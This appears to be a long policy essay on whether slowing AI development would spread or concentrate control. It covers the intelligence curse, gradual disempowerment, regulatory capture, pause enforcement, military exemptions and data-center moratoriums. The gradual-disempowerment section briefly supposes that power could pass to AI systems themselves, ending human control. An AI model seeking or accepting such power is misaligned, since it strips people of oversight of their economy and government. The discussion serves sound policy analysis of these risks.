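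As wages disappear, so do the taxes on them, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift in public accounts. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Without wages to tax, a government gets no revenue back from what it spends on schools and hospitals. It may also hesitate to fund them by taxing AI companies heavily, for fear of falling behind countries that don't.

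Economists have long studied a "resource curse" in countries that live on oil or minerals. Many of these countries neglect their people, but the record is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Norway did better still, with an oil fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

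Drago and Laine accept that fear of revolt led Oman's rulers to build a welfare state, but they expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolts hopeless. They also think a regime could take back its concessions once the threat had passed. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. A study they cite found that most countries became less democratic after an oil discovery, but those already fairly democratic did not.

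So the comparison with oil supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" suggests. Rulers whose income doesn't depend on the public are freer to neglect it, but whether they do so depends on politics. Retired people have no labor to withdraw, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. For the intelligence curse to take hold in these countries, voters would have to lose their influence, as well as workers their power to strike.

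Norway also suggests why speed matters, because it had good institutions before it had the money. If AI replaced most labor within a few years, a country with weak institutions would have no time to build better ones. Even a strong democracy would have to decide who gets the new income while most of its citizens were losing their economic importance. Drago and Laine propose building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, putting it under ordinary people's control, and strengthening democratic institutions. Someone who wants to slow AI can accept their diagnosis, but still has to show that people would use the delay for measures like these.

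### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, don't even assume that somebody powerful benefits. They argue that people influence the economy and the state deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because these systems need them to function. Labor has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so most production is by people and for people. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers who come from the population and won't tolerate unlimited harm to it.

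If AI does the work, people lose their influence as workers and much of their influence as consumers, because lower wages leave them less to spend and companies cater to them less. Managers who insist on human decisions lose to managers who delegate them to AI, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People could try to use the law to protect their place in the economy, but AI companies would have more money to spend on shaping laws and opinions, and each success would make them richer. Eventually people might live comfortably in an economy they could no longer direct, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could put both to more profitable use. Power might even pass to the AI systems themselves, so this process could end human control as well as concentrate it.

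Kulveit and colleagues claim that all this could follow from small, steady improvements in AI. If they are right, slowing AI would postpone the outcome but not prevent it. Still, some of the pressures they describe depend on the pace of development. New technologies often develop faster than regulators can respond, and people took years to learn to cope with spam and addictive social media. People also stop training for a job once they expect AI to take it, so expecting fast progress can make them dependent on AI before it is good enough to replace them. Slower development would ease these pressures, but Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

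Jedlička's objection that people would fight such a decline applies here, since Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe reactions that make the original problem worse. They expect some resistance but predict that the growing wealth of AI companies will overcome it. They give reasons for this prediction but no measurements to support it.

O'Neill and colleagues instead blame an economic system whose goal is endless growth, and they quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that mass unemployment caused by AI would be the fault of capitalism. They propose treating AI as a commons, capping the resources it uses, and favoring tools over systems that act on their own. If they are right, slowing the industry would not change its incentives, and who owns AI matters more than how fast it improves.

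### Leverage that may not last

These accounts strengthen the argument that workers should use their power to strike while they still have it, and they extend that argument to anyone whose cooperation a government needs. If people wait for proof of the danger, they may no longer be able to act on it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will replace most labor. A permanent public share of AI profits would be worth 100 units to workers if it does, and nothing if it doesn't. To win that share, they need a general strike that costs them 5 units. If they strike now, they have a 60% chance of success, so their expected gain is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 25. If they wait until they know whether AI will replace them, they avoid an unnecessary strike, but their chance of success may have fallen to 20%. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 − 5) = 7.5. With these numbers, they should strike now if waiting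 would lower their chance of success below 55%.

This reverses Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting to develop wilderness. Land can still be developed after a delay, but workers who wait may no longer be able to strike effectively.

Workers' leverage may not decline steadily as AI improves. If AI did nine-tenths of the work at a port but could not operate the cranes, a strike by the crane drivers would still close the port, and with fewer workers to pay, the employer could afford to offer each driver more. Leverage might therefore last a long time and then vanish when AI can do the last essential task, which would make it hard to tell how much time is left. The people with the most leverage near the end might also be a small group who could bargain only for themselves.

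Workers' gains also have to last after workers lose the power that won them. Drago and Laine's doubt about Oman applies here, because a company or government that made a concession out of fear can withdraw it when the fear is gone. A wage agreement might last three years. Shares in AI companies would be harder to take away if millions of people owned them, although a government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate the shares.

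Workers can also lose their leverage by using it early. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Andrew Ure described how Lancashire mill owners, tired of strikes by their cotton spinners, asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that would run itself, and he built one. An employer who expects trouble from workers has an extra reason to automate, so a strike that wins nothing permanent may leave the strikers worse off.

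Beliefs about leverage can also be self-fulfilling. Jedlička gives the familiar example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before such AI exists, which would mean that people act while they still have leverage. But if workers believe that AI has already made strikes useless, they may not organize any, and employers would then have as little to fear as if the belief were true.

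### How concentrated AI is today

All three accounts start from the premise that a few organizations already dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued since 2023, and again in *Artificial Power*, that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in large technology companies. But the degree of concentration depends on what one measures.

There are few leading AI developers. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental*, a report in *Fortune*, Angelo (2026) counts a handful of laboratories in the United States and China. Jedlička names seven giants that control leading research (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), along with a few others such as Oracle. He does not list OpenAI among the giants, but notes that technology companies and entrepreneurs helped fund its start.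 A laboratory can thus compete with its rivals while depending on an investor or supplier they share.

In January 2025 the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Project Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. An opinion article in the Asia Times reports that stock market listings could value companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Angelo cites an estimate that AI investment added about $550 billion to the fortunes of American technology billionaires in 2025. These figures show that wealth is concentrating in few hands, but they are weaker evidence of control, since a rich company still has to obey the law and can still lose its customers.

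Computing power may matter more, because it limits who can compete at all. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most advanced models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. To keep up, a developer needed four or five times as much each year, and cheaper chips offset only part of the added cost. A university or a small country cannot sustain that spending for long.

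By contrast, the best models seem to be only slightly ahead of the rest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts the gap between the most advanced AI and what the public can use at a few months at most. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are rapidly catching up with closed ones.

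However, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate includes models that people use through a company's servers. The company can raise the price, monitor customers or end the service, so customers can use the model but don't control it. An open-weight model gives them more independence because the developer cannot take it back. The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore the more important of the two for judging how concentrated control is.

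### Competition, cheap models and slow adoption

Competition between AI companies is a good defense against a coup. If several companies have similar systems, none has a decisive ability to itself, and each has a reason to expose another's plot. But competition does much less to stop the intelligence curse or gradual disempowerment, because it drives both. In Drago and Laine's account, a company lays off its staff because its competitors have done so. Having ten competing AI companies instead of one would not necessarily reduce the number of workers replaced.

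Falling prices have similarly mixed effects. Drago and Laine borrow a comparison from the paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. Open-weight models could make AI widely available, as iron did with weapons. But free models don't make people equal, because someone with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with a laptop. Cheap AI also gives a worker little bargaining power if her employer can use it in her place just as cheaply. Open-weight models carry a separate danger because people can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the models.

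In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor question the speed that all these fears assume. As a review in Jotwell explains, they distinguish the invention of a technology from innovation, which is using it to make useful products, and from diffusion, which is its widespread adoption. Training a better language model is an invention, building a legal research tool with it is an innovation, and diffusion requires law firms to buy the tool and change how they work. Narayanan estimates in his slides for the paper that the transformative effects will take decades. He and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organizations, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

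If they are right, workers will keep their leverage for a long time and need not hurry to use it, and there will be time to correct mistakes. They advise making society more resilient and helping AI spread, which is nearly the opposite of what most resisters want. However, they present their forecast as the median outcome and do not give probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of fast replacement at only one in five might still want insurance against it.

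The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, so a slow start does not show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. Its conclusion offers little support for resisting AI, though, because it calls for the United States and its allies to keep control of the technology and not to slow their defenses.

The argument that AI will spread slowly answers some fears better than others. Drago and Laine's prediction depends on companies throughout the economy adopting AI, which they say regulation, union pressure and skeptical managers could delay. A coup might require only one army to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that humans will supervise AI addresses the fear of machines taking over, but it doesn't establish which humans will supervise, and control could still rest with a very small number of people and organizations.

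Slowing AI may not be the right way to prevent concentrated control. In the *Asia Times* article, Derek Levine considers concentrated control over information a more serious danger than runaway superintelligence. He worries that people who ask an AI the same question will get different answers, shaped by choices they cannot see. He still opposes slowing AI and recommends competition and transparency instead. These would address his worry more directly than a delay, which could leave the same companies in charge. A badly designed restriction might even protect those companies from new competitors.

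### What the heads of the laboratories say

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". He also thought chance had played some part in who ended up leading the companies. He had warned in a January 2026 essay about personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would bring. Amodei and his six cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Angelo.

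This admission is useful evidence because a company has little to gain from telling the public that its leaders have too much power. But the pledge only covers what the founders own. They could give away every dollar and still decide what their models will do and who may use them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a similar point about a decision that Anthropic later reversed. He thinks the problem was that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he considers many laboratory leaders thoughtful and serious.

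In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was important that the company's board could fire him. The board did so that November, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the employees prevailed because OpenAI could not build its models without them. If AI systems ever do most of that work, a company's employees will lose this leverage, whether they would have used it to keep a leader or to remove one.

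## How slowing AI could concentrate control

Slowing AI might stop one company or government from getting too far ahead, but someone has to enforce the limits, and that gives the enforcer power. The enforcer may need to monitor what people do with computers, and may exempt its own army. Costly rules may drive out small companies, and limits on open-weight models may leave capable AI with a few firms. Anyone who wants to slow AI for fear of concentrated control has to show that slowing it would prevent more concentration than it would cause.

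### Surveillance and a world authority

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known argument that survival could require a very strong authority. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning nuclear physics would only delay the discovery, because scientists abroad and some of the banned researchers would still make it. Governments could never confiscate every piece of glass, so they would have to watch everyone.

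Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and resolving conflicts with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. As an example of how states might prevent crimes, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes what the wearer is doing and alerts an officer, who can send a drone or the police. He calculated that if this cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. Resolving conflicts, he wrote, would require an institution that could overrule any country or, in theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

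Bostrom argued only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, and he gave no verdict on whether to build such institutions. He warned that they could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. But he kept this discussion short because he considered the drawbacks well known. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objected that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should look for new drawbacks too.

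In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that movement toward world government is the great political danger. He reasoned that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders still believes in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and what those leaders see there demoralizes them. Under a world government, leaders would have no rival countries to compare it with. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

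Writing again for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He warned that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could prepare the way for a totalitarian one. He admitted that the 5% was a guess, and it covers such a long period that it is little help in judging a pause of a few years. Caplan's theory also gives a reason to fear AI itself, because he thought the great technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. An AI system that ran indefinitely and never departed from the regime's ideology might do that.

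Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks fear could lead to a world government. In his religious terms, the Antichrist would take over by talking constantly about Armageddon. Novels from a century ago about a ruler of the world never explained how he gained power. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel suggested that the explanation is people's fear, since 1945, of apocalyptic weapons. His interviewer offered Bostrom's call for "effective global governance" as a recent example, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. Thiel imagines people demanding a single government that logs every keystroke so that nobody can program a dangerous AI. He wonders whether this would be a move "from the frying pan into the fire", as Deseret News (2025) quotes him.

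Deseret News also points out that Thiel and his companies would benefit if governments left AI alone. Fortune (2026) remarks that the villain in a later essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel. Thiel's interests are a reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it.

The history since 1945 only partly supports the idea that fear of a catastrophe concentrates power. Bostrom notes that the superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament, with no authority strong enough to enforce more. He takes this as a warning that the world may not act in time. The same history also suggests that fear of a catastrophe doesn't easily produce a world state, because governments also fear each other. They may be quicker to use the danger to expand their powers at home.

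### Inspecting data centers instead

Logging every keystroke would make sense only if people could build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Training a frontier model currently takes an enormous data center, much as a real atomic bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can look for either without searching people's homes. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centers were idle.

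This would work only as long as dangerous AI needed so much computing power. A California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A powerful desktop computer performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 32,000 years to do that many. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the number of operations needed by two-thirds each year. After ten years, the same computer could train an equally capable model in about six months. Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause that it might last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware and nobody could govern it.

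Governments could try to prevent this by also banning research into better methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. But they would then have to police ideas, as in Bostrom's story about glass and batteries, and that is much more intrusive than inspecting buildings. Governments could probably enforce a one-year suspension by inspecting large sites, but probably not a permanent ban.

### An exemption for the military

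A pause could also concentrate control without any global authority. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire if a government stops civilian development but exempts national security, so the work moves to the military. He expects this would bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, and perhaps less competent safety research. The shift could also make AI-enabled coups more likely.

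He cites no example involving AI, but Bostrom's earlier paper describes a close historical parallel. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on it. He and Albert Einstein later warned President Roosevelt, and the government eventually responded with the Manhattan Project, an urgent program to build an atomic bomb. After the war, many of the scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but they no longer had much influence over nuclear policy. The parallel is imperfect because the United States feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Still, it shows that a government warned about a dangerous technology may decide to develop it in secret.

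Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone to object. A civilian laboratory's customers can leave, and its employees can resign and criticize it in public, as Coxon did at Anthropic. But someone who revealed what a classified program was doing could go to prison.

The simplest remedy is not to exempt the military. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the United States could exempt AI models developed for national security, but he thinks this is probably a bad idea. He points out that the country won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on making and moving nuclear material.

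In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes other restrictions on governments. He argues that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use fully autonomous weapons at home. He would also ban the bulk purchase of Americans' personal data for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These rules would make it harder to use military AI against the public. But the testing requirements in the framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay apply to companies, so they might not cover a secret government laboratory.

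### Rules that shield the largest developers

Regulation can protect large companies from competition if complying with it costs about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Kahn reports is $65 billion, but 4% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year and all of it for one that brings in $20 million. A large company might support burdensome rules because they hurt its smaller competitors more. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

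David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of seeking this. Kahn reports that Sacks thinks Anthropic is using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. Sacks calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans get driver's licenses, and predicts long queues for model approval while China, which would not adopt the same rules, gains ground. He also objects on principle, saying that Amodei believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize".

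Eric Miller, a consultant, made a similar charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only companies with Anthropic's resources could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not handle the compliance work. He compared the proposal to an approval process designed by drug companies that is too costly for makers of generic drugs, but gave no figures for AI.

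Amodei's proposal is narrower than these descriptions suggest. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass safety tests. Outside evaluators would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Anthropic had previously focused on laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, because badly aimed rules could burden companies without reducing the risk. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules.

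Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Almost any ten-person start-up would be exempt. In 2025, Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million for a disclosure proposal, according to PPC Land, so the newer threshold is more favorable to smaller companies. According to Kahn, Amodei told his critics in August that he tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while giving smaller ones an advantage.

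Amodei and Sacks also disagree about institutions. Amodei thinks Silicon Valley libertarians tend to expect all regulation to end in capture, while people elsewhere see it as a restraint on corporate power. An impartial regulator spreads power in one sense, because the head of a company no longer decides alone whether a dangerous product is safe enough to sell. But if no one can overrule the regulator, the decision has only moved from the company to the regulator.

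Anthropic suggests several checks. The agency might have to sue a company instead of punishing it directly, and it might be allowed to act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, agencies could rate the evaluators and assign good ones at random. But Anthropic presents many of these checks as options, so a legislature could adopt the power to block models without the protections against abusing it.

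Kahn replies to Sacks that plenty of industries stay competitive under safety rules. San Francisco, for example, regulates restaurants closely and has more than 3,000 of them. Chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but he thinks the public is still better off having the rules. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. His reply answers the claim that regulation inevitably destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where there are only a handful of developers and losing one would matter much more. China's labeling rules also don't address Sacks's worry about long waits for approval.

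Exempting small companies may not protect them fully. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that start-ups dispute the claim that such exemptions spare them higher compliance burdens, though he doesn't say how large those burdens are. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. An Anthropic representative told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million threshold, but the magazine wrote that a handful of promising ones might.

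The exemptions also limit how much safety the rules can provide, because rules based on size won't cover a small company that learns to train a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually have to replace the computing threshold. If legislators also dropped the revenue and spending thresholds, small companies would face the full burden of the rules just as they became able to compete at the frontier.

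Companies can also benefit from what their proposals leave vague. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework gives far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress adopted such a plan, developers might escape state rules long before the federal ones worked. Anthropic's framework opposes overriding state law unless Congress first enacts federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

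Sacks is right that Anthropic could profit from rules that kept competitors out, but the rules it has proposed mainly restrict Anthropic and other companies of its size. Regulatory capture is still a risk to guard against in the final law, but Anthropic's potential to profit is weak evidence that capture is the purpose of its proposals.

### Limits on open-weight models

Safety rules can favor closed models even if nobody intends it. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would judge a model's risk with its safeguards in place, and in extreme cases the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can maintain the safeguards and cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Two equally capable models could therefore be judged differently, leaving the public with only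 the closed one. Miller predicts that businesses would then have to buy access from companies like Anthropic.

To reduce the risk from some dangerous biotechnology, Bostrom suggested that governments could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone own a machine that makes DNA. Governments would not have to watch the whole population, but everyone else would depend on those providers. A government that wants to control dangerous AI without intrusive surveillance may face the same trade-off.

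Relying on a few providers also makes it easier for a government to decide who gets access. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The British government has since been assessing how losing access to leading American models would harm Britain, according to a Financial Times story that Kahn summarizes. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model that British companies had already downloaded.

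Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. He argues that these models only partly reduce the concentration of power because of the computing power they need, but users with their own copy can at least refuse a company's terms.

The effect of restricting open-weight models depends on how far behind the restriction keeps them. The research group METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, open-weight models held a year behind the best closed models could complete tasks less than a third as long. If all development slowed so that each doubling took 14 months, open-weight models a year behind could complete tasks slightly more than half as long. Slowing the most advanced models can therefore narrow the gap between the leading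 companies and the public, while restricting open-weight models widens it.

### When slowing is the greater danger

Suppose fast development has a 10% chance of leading to concentrated control, and slowing it would cut that risk by a quarter, or 2.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the authority enforcing the limits has a 0.25% chance each year of turning into a tyranny or enabling one. If the authority lasts two years, it adds about half a percentage point of risk, so slowing makes concentrated control less likely overall. If it lasts ten years, the two effects roughly cancel out, and if it lasts forty, it adds about 9.5 points.

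These invented numbers illustrate how an authority can remain dangerous long after the pause it was created to enforce. A one-year pause could create an agency that lasts forty years. The benefit of slowing AI is also uncertain. It is larger if one developer is pulling ahead or AI is speeding up its own development, and smaller if delay only postpones someone taking control.

| Condition | Slowing is more likely to spread control if | Slowing is more likely to concentrate control if |
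|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Courts or other states can overrule the enforcer | Nobody can overrule the enforcer |
| Governments | Military programs face the same limits | Governments exempt themselves |
| Developers | Several remain and new ones can enter | Only one or two can afford to comply |
| Duration | The limits and the agency expire unless renewed | Neither has an end date |
| Revocation | The people affected can end it through their representatives | Only the enforcer can end it |

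A voluntary agreement among laboratories would create the least new power, and it is more likely to collapse than to become a tyranny. Bostrom thinks a pause is relatively attractive if a leading developer uses some of its own lead for extra precautions. Nobody has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. It also makes control less concentrated, since the leader's advantage shrinks. If all the leading laboratories slowed together, they would keep their positions relative to each other, but outsiders could catch up. The same few executives would still decide for everyone else, and companies that coordinate how fast they develop AI might go on to coordinate prices.

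National licensing could spread control or concentrate it. A law with court review, exemptions for small developers and an expiry date would limit what the heads of AI companies can decide alone. If the same law exempted the military, the government could hold back civilian developers while advancing its own program in secret. Bostrom expects government moratoriums to increase the risk of militarization and of leaders using the state to seize more power. For someone whose main fear is concentrated control, a permanent licensing system with a military exemption could well be worse than fast development with several competing companies. A system that covered the military and expired unless renewed would probably be better than fast development, especially if a single company were pulling ahead.

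An international treaty could close the military loophole if it covered every new frontier system and inspectors could verify compliance, but it might be the hardest measure to end. Bostrom warns that a moratorium might become permanent if tight global enforcement stopped AI development everywhere. The officials in charge might also keep extending it if they were always healthy people with decades left to live, who had more to gain from waiting than the old and the sick. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an informal online debate in which antra, a critic of pausing, argued that politics would make a pause virtually impossible to lift. Antra also expected lobbyists and businesses threatened by AI to take control of the pause, but gave little evidence for either prediction.

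A treaty need not create a world government. Independent countries could send inspectors to data centers without giving them an army. People could still compare their rulers with those of other countries, and Caplan considers this comparison the main obstacle to lasting tyranny. A treaty could also let members withdraw, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does on three months' notice.

That treaty also lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while its other members give them up. An AI treaty with a similar privilege could concentrate control in a few governments without creating a world state. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies carries some of this risk. The coalition's members would keep their sovereignty and share advanced chips with each other while denying them to adversaries. He hopes every country will eventually join, but until then, governments outside would have less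 say over the technology than those inside.

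## Whether resistance can slow AI

All of these arrangements assume that someone can make AI developers slow down. The main obstacle is competition. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, so developers might race even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

### Why everyone may race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the AI labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives invented scores for A, and B's follow the same pattern.

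| What happens | A's score if a lead is worth the danger | A's score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

If a lead is worth the danger, A does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and score 1, when each could have scored 3 if both had slowed down. If a lead is not worth the danger, perhaps because the winner would lose control of its own system, A does best to slow down as long as B does too. But A would still race if it expected B to race, so both will slow down only if each trusts the other to do so.

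People disagree about which column applies. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause because China won't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. OpenAI's leaders seem closer to the other column. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they wrote on 30 November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They added that they must make major safety decisions without knowing whether their rivals follow comparable standards.

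Verification could make slowing down the better choice even in the first column. If the scores are monthly and both developers keep an agreement to slow down for a year, each scores 12 × 3 = 36. If both would go back to racing once either caught the other cheating, a developer that cheats for k months before discovery scores 4k + (12 − k), which is more than 36 only if k is above 8. If inspectors would notice within two months, the cheater scores at most 18.

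A pause enforced by inspectors works only if two months of secret progress isn't enough for a permanent lead. A fixed end date also encourages cheating. With the same inspectors, a developer gains by cheating once fewer than three months remain, and each developer, expecting the other to cheat then, has a reason to start even earlier. It is probably better to end a pause when the systems meet a safety standard.

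In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, which could include a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI followed. But according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. If companies in the same country hesitate to give evaluators full access, rival governments will probably be even more reluctant.

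### Refusal, boycotts and union contracts

People who refuse to use AI reduce demand for it only slightly. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions with Anthropic, the company would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.4% of its annualized revenue of $65 billion. If they switched to a competitor, they would not slow AI.

In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, the programmer Alice Cecile (2026) considers AI an unfolding disaster and sympathizes with people who refuse to use it. She still thinks a boycott cannot eliminate it. She accepts that refusal and regulation might help but doubts that they will be enough. Her view is harder to dismiss than the same claim from someone selling AI.

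Unions have achieved more, though mostly over how employers use AI. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios could not count AI as a writer or make a writer use it. Studios also had to tell writers if material they gave them came from AI. This addressed the writers' fear about rewrite fees. But the contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and it did not cover producers who never signed it.

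Video game performers struck for nearly a year and won a contract in 2025 that requires their consent before a company uses a digital copy of their voice or likeness. They can suspend that consent during a strike, so the company can't use the copies to replace them. This protects some of the bargaining power that automation would otherwise take away.

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States had a stronger position because nobody can move a port overseas. Their current contract, which runs until 2030, prohibits fully automated equipment and protects jobs when employers introduce partly automated cranes. A film studio or software company can move work much more easily. None of these contracts restricts AI research, and even the longest expires in 2030, so workers may have to win the same protections again when AI is more capable.

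### Limits on data centers

Data centers are easier to obstruct because they need land, power and permits. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on data centers in the United States. According to *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026), the order suspends permits for up to a year while officials write new rules, and it applies to data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts.

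Local governments were already moving to pause data center construction, and by August at least one city or county in most states had done so, though governors and state lawmakers hesitated to copy New York, as Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*. When Mooresville, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month pause on new applications in November, 56 other municipalities in the state had already adopted moratoriums, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026).

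The campaign was still growing in December. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a law with strict rules was on its way to Hochul. When lawmakers in New Mexico proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". Governor-elect Deb Haaland has since promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing an 18-month one, according to *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (KRWG, 2026). One of the original sponsors now worries that some new supporters will weaken the rules that follow the pause. These supporters include politicians who backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI.

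Texas has tried to manage the growth instead. Under a state law passed in 2025, very large electricity users that connect from 2026 onward must let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. This protects households from blackouts, but companies can build as many data centers as the grid can supply. Texas counties also have very little authority over zoning, so residents who want a local pause have fewer options than those in North Carolina.

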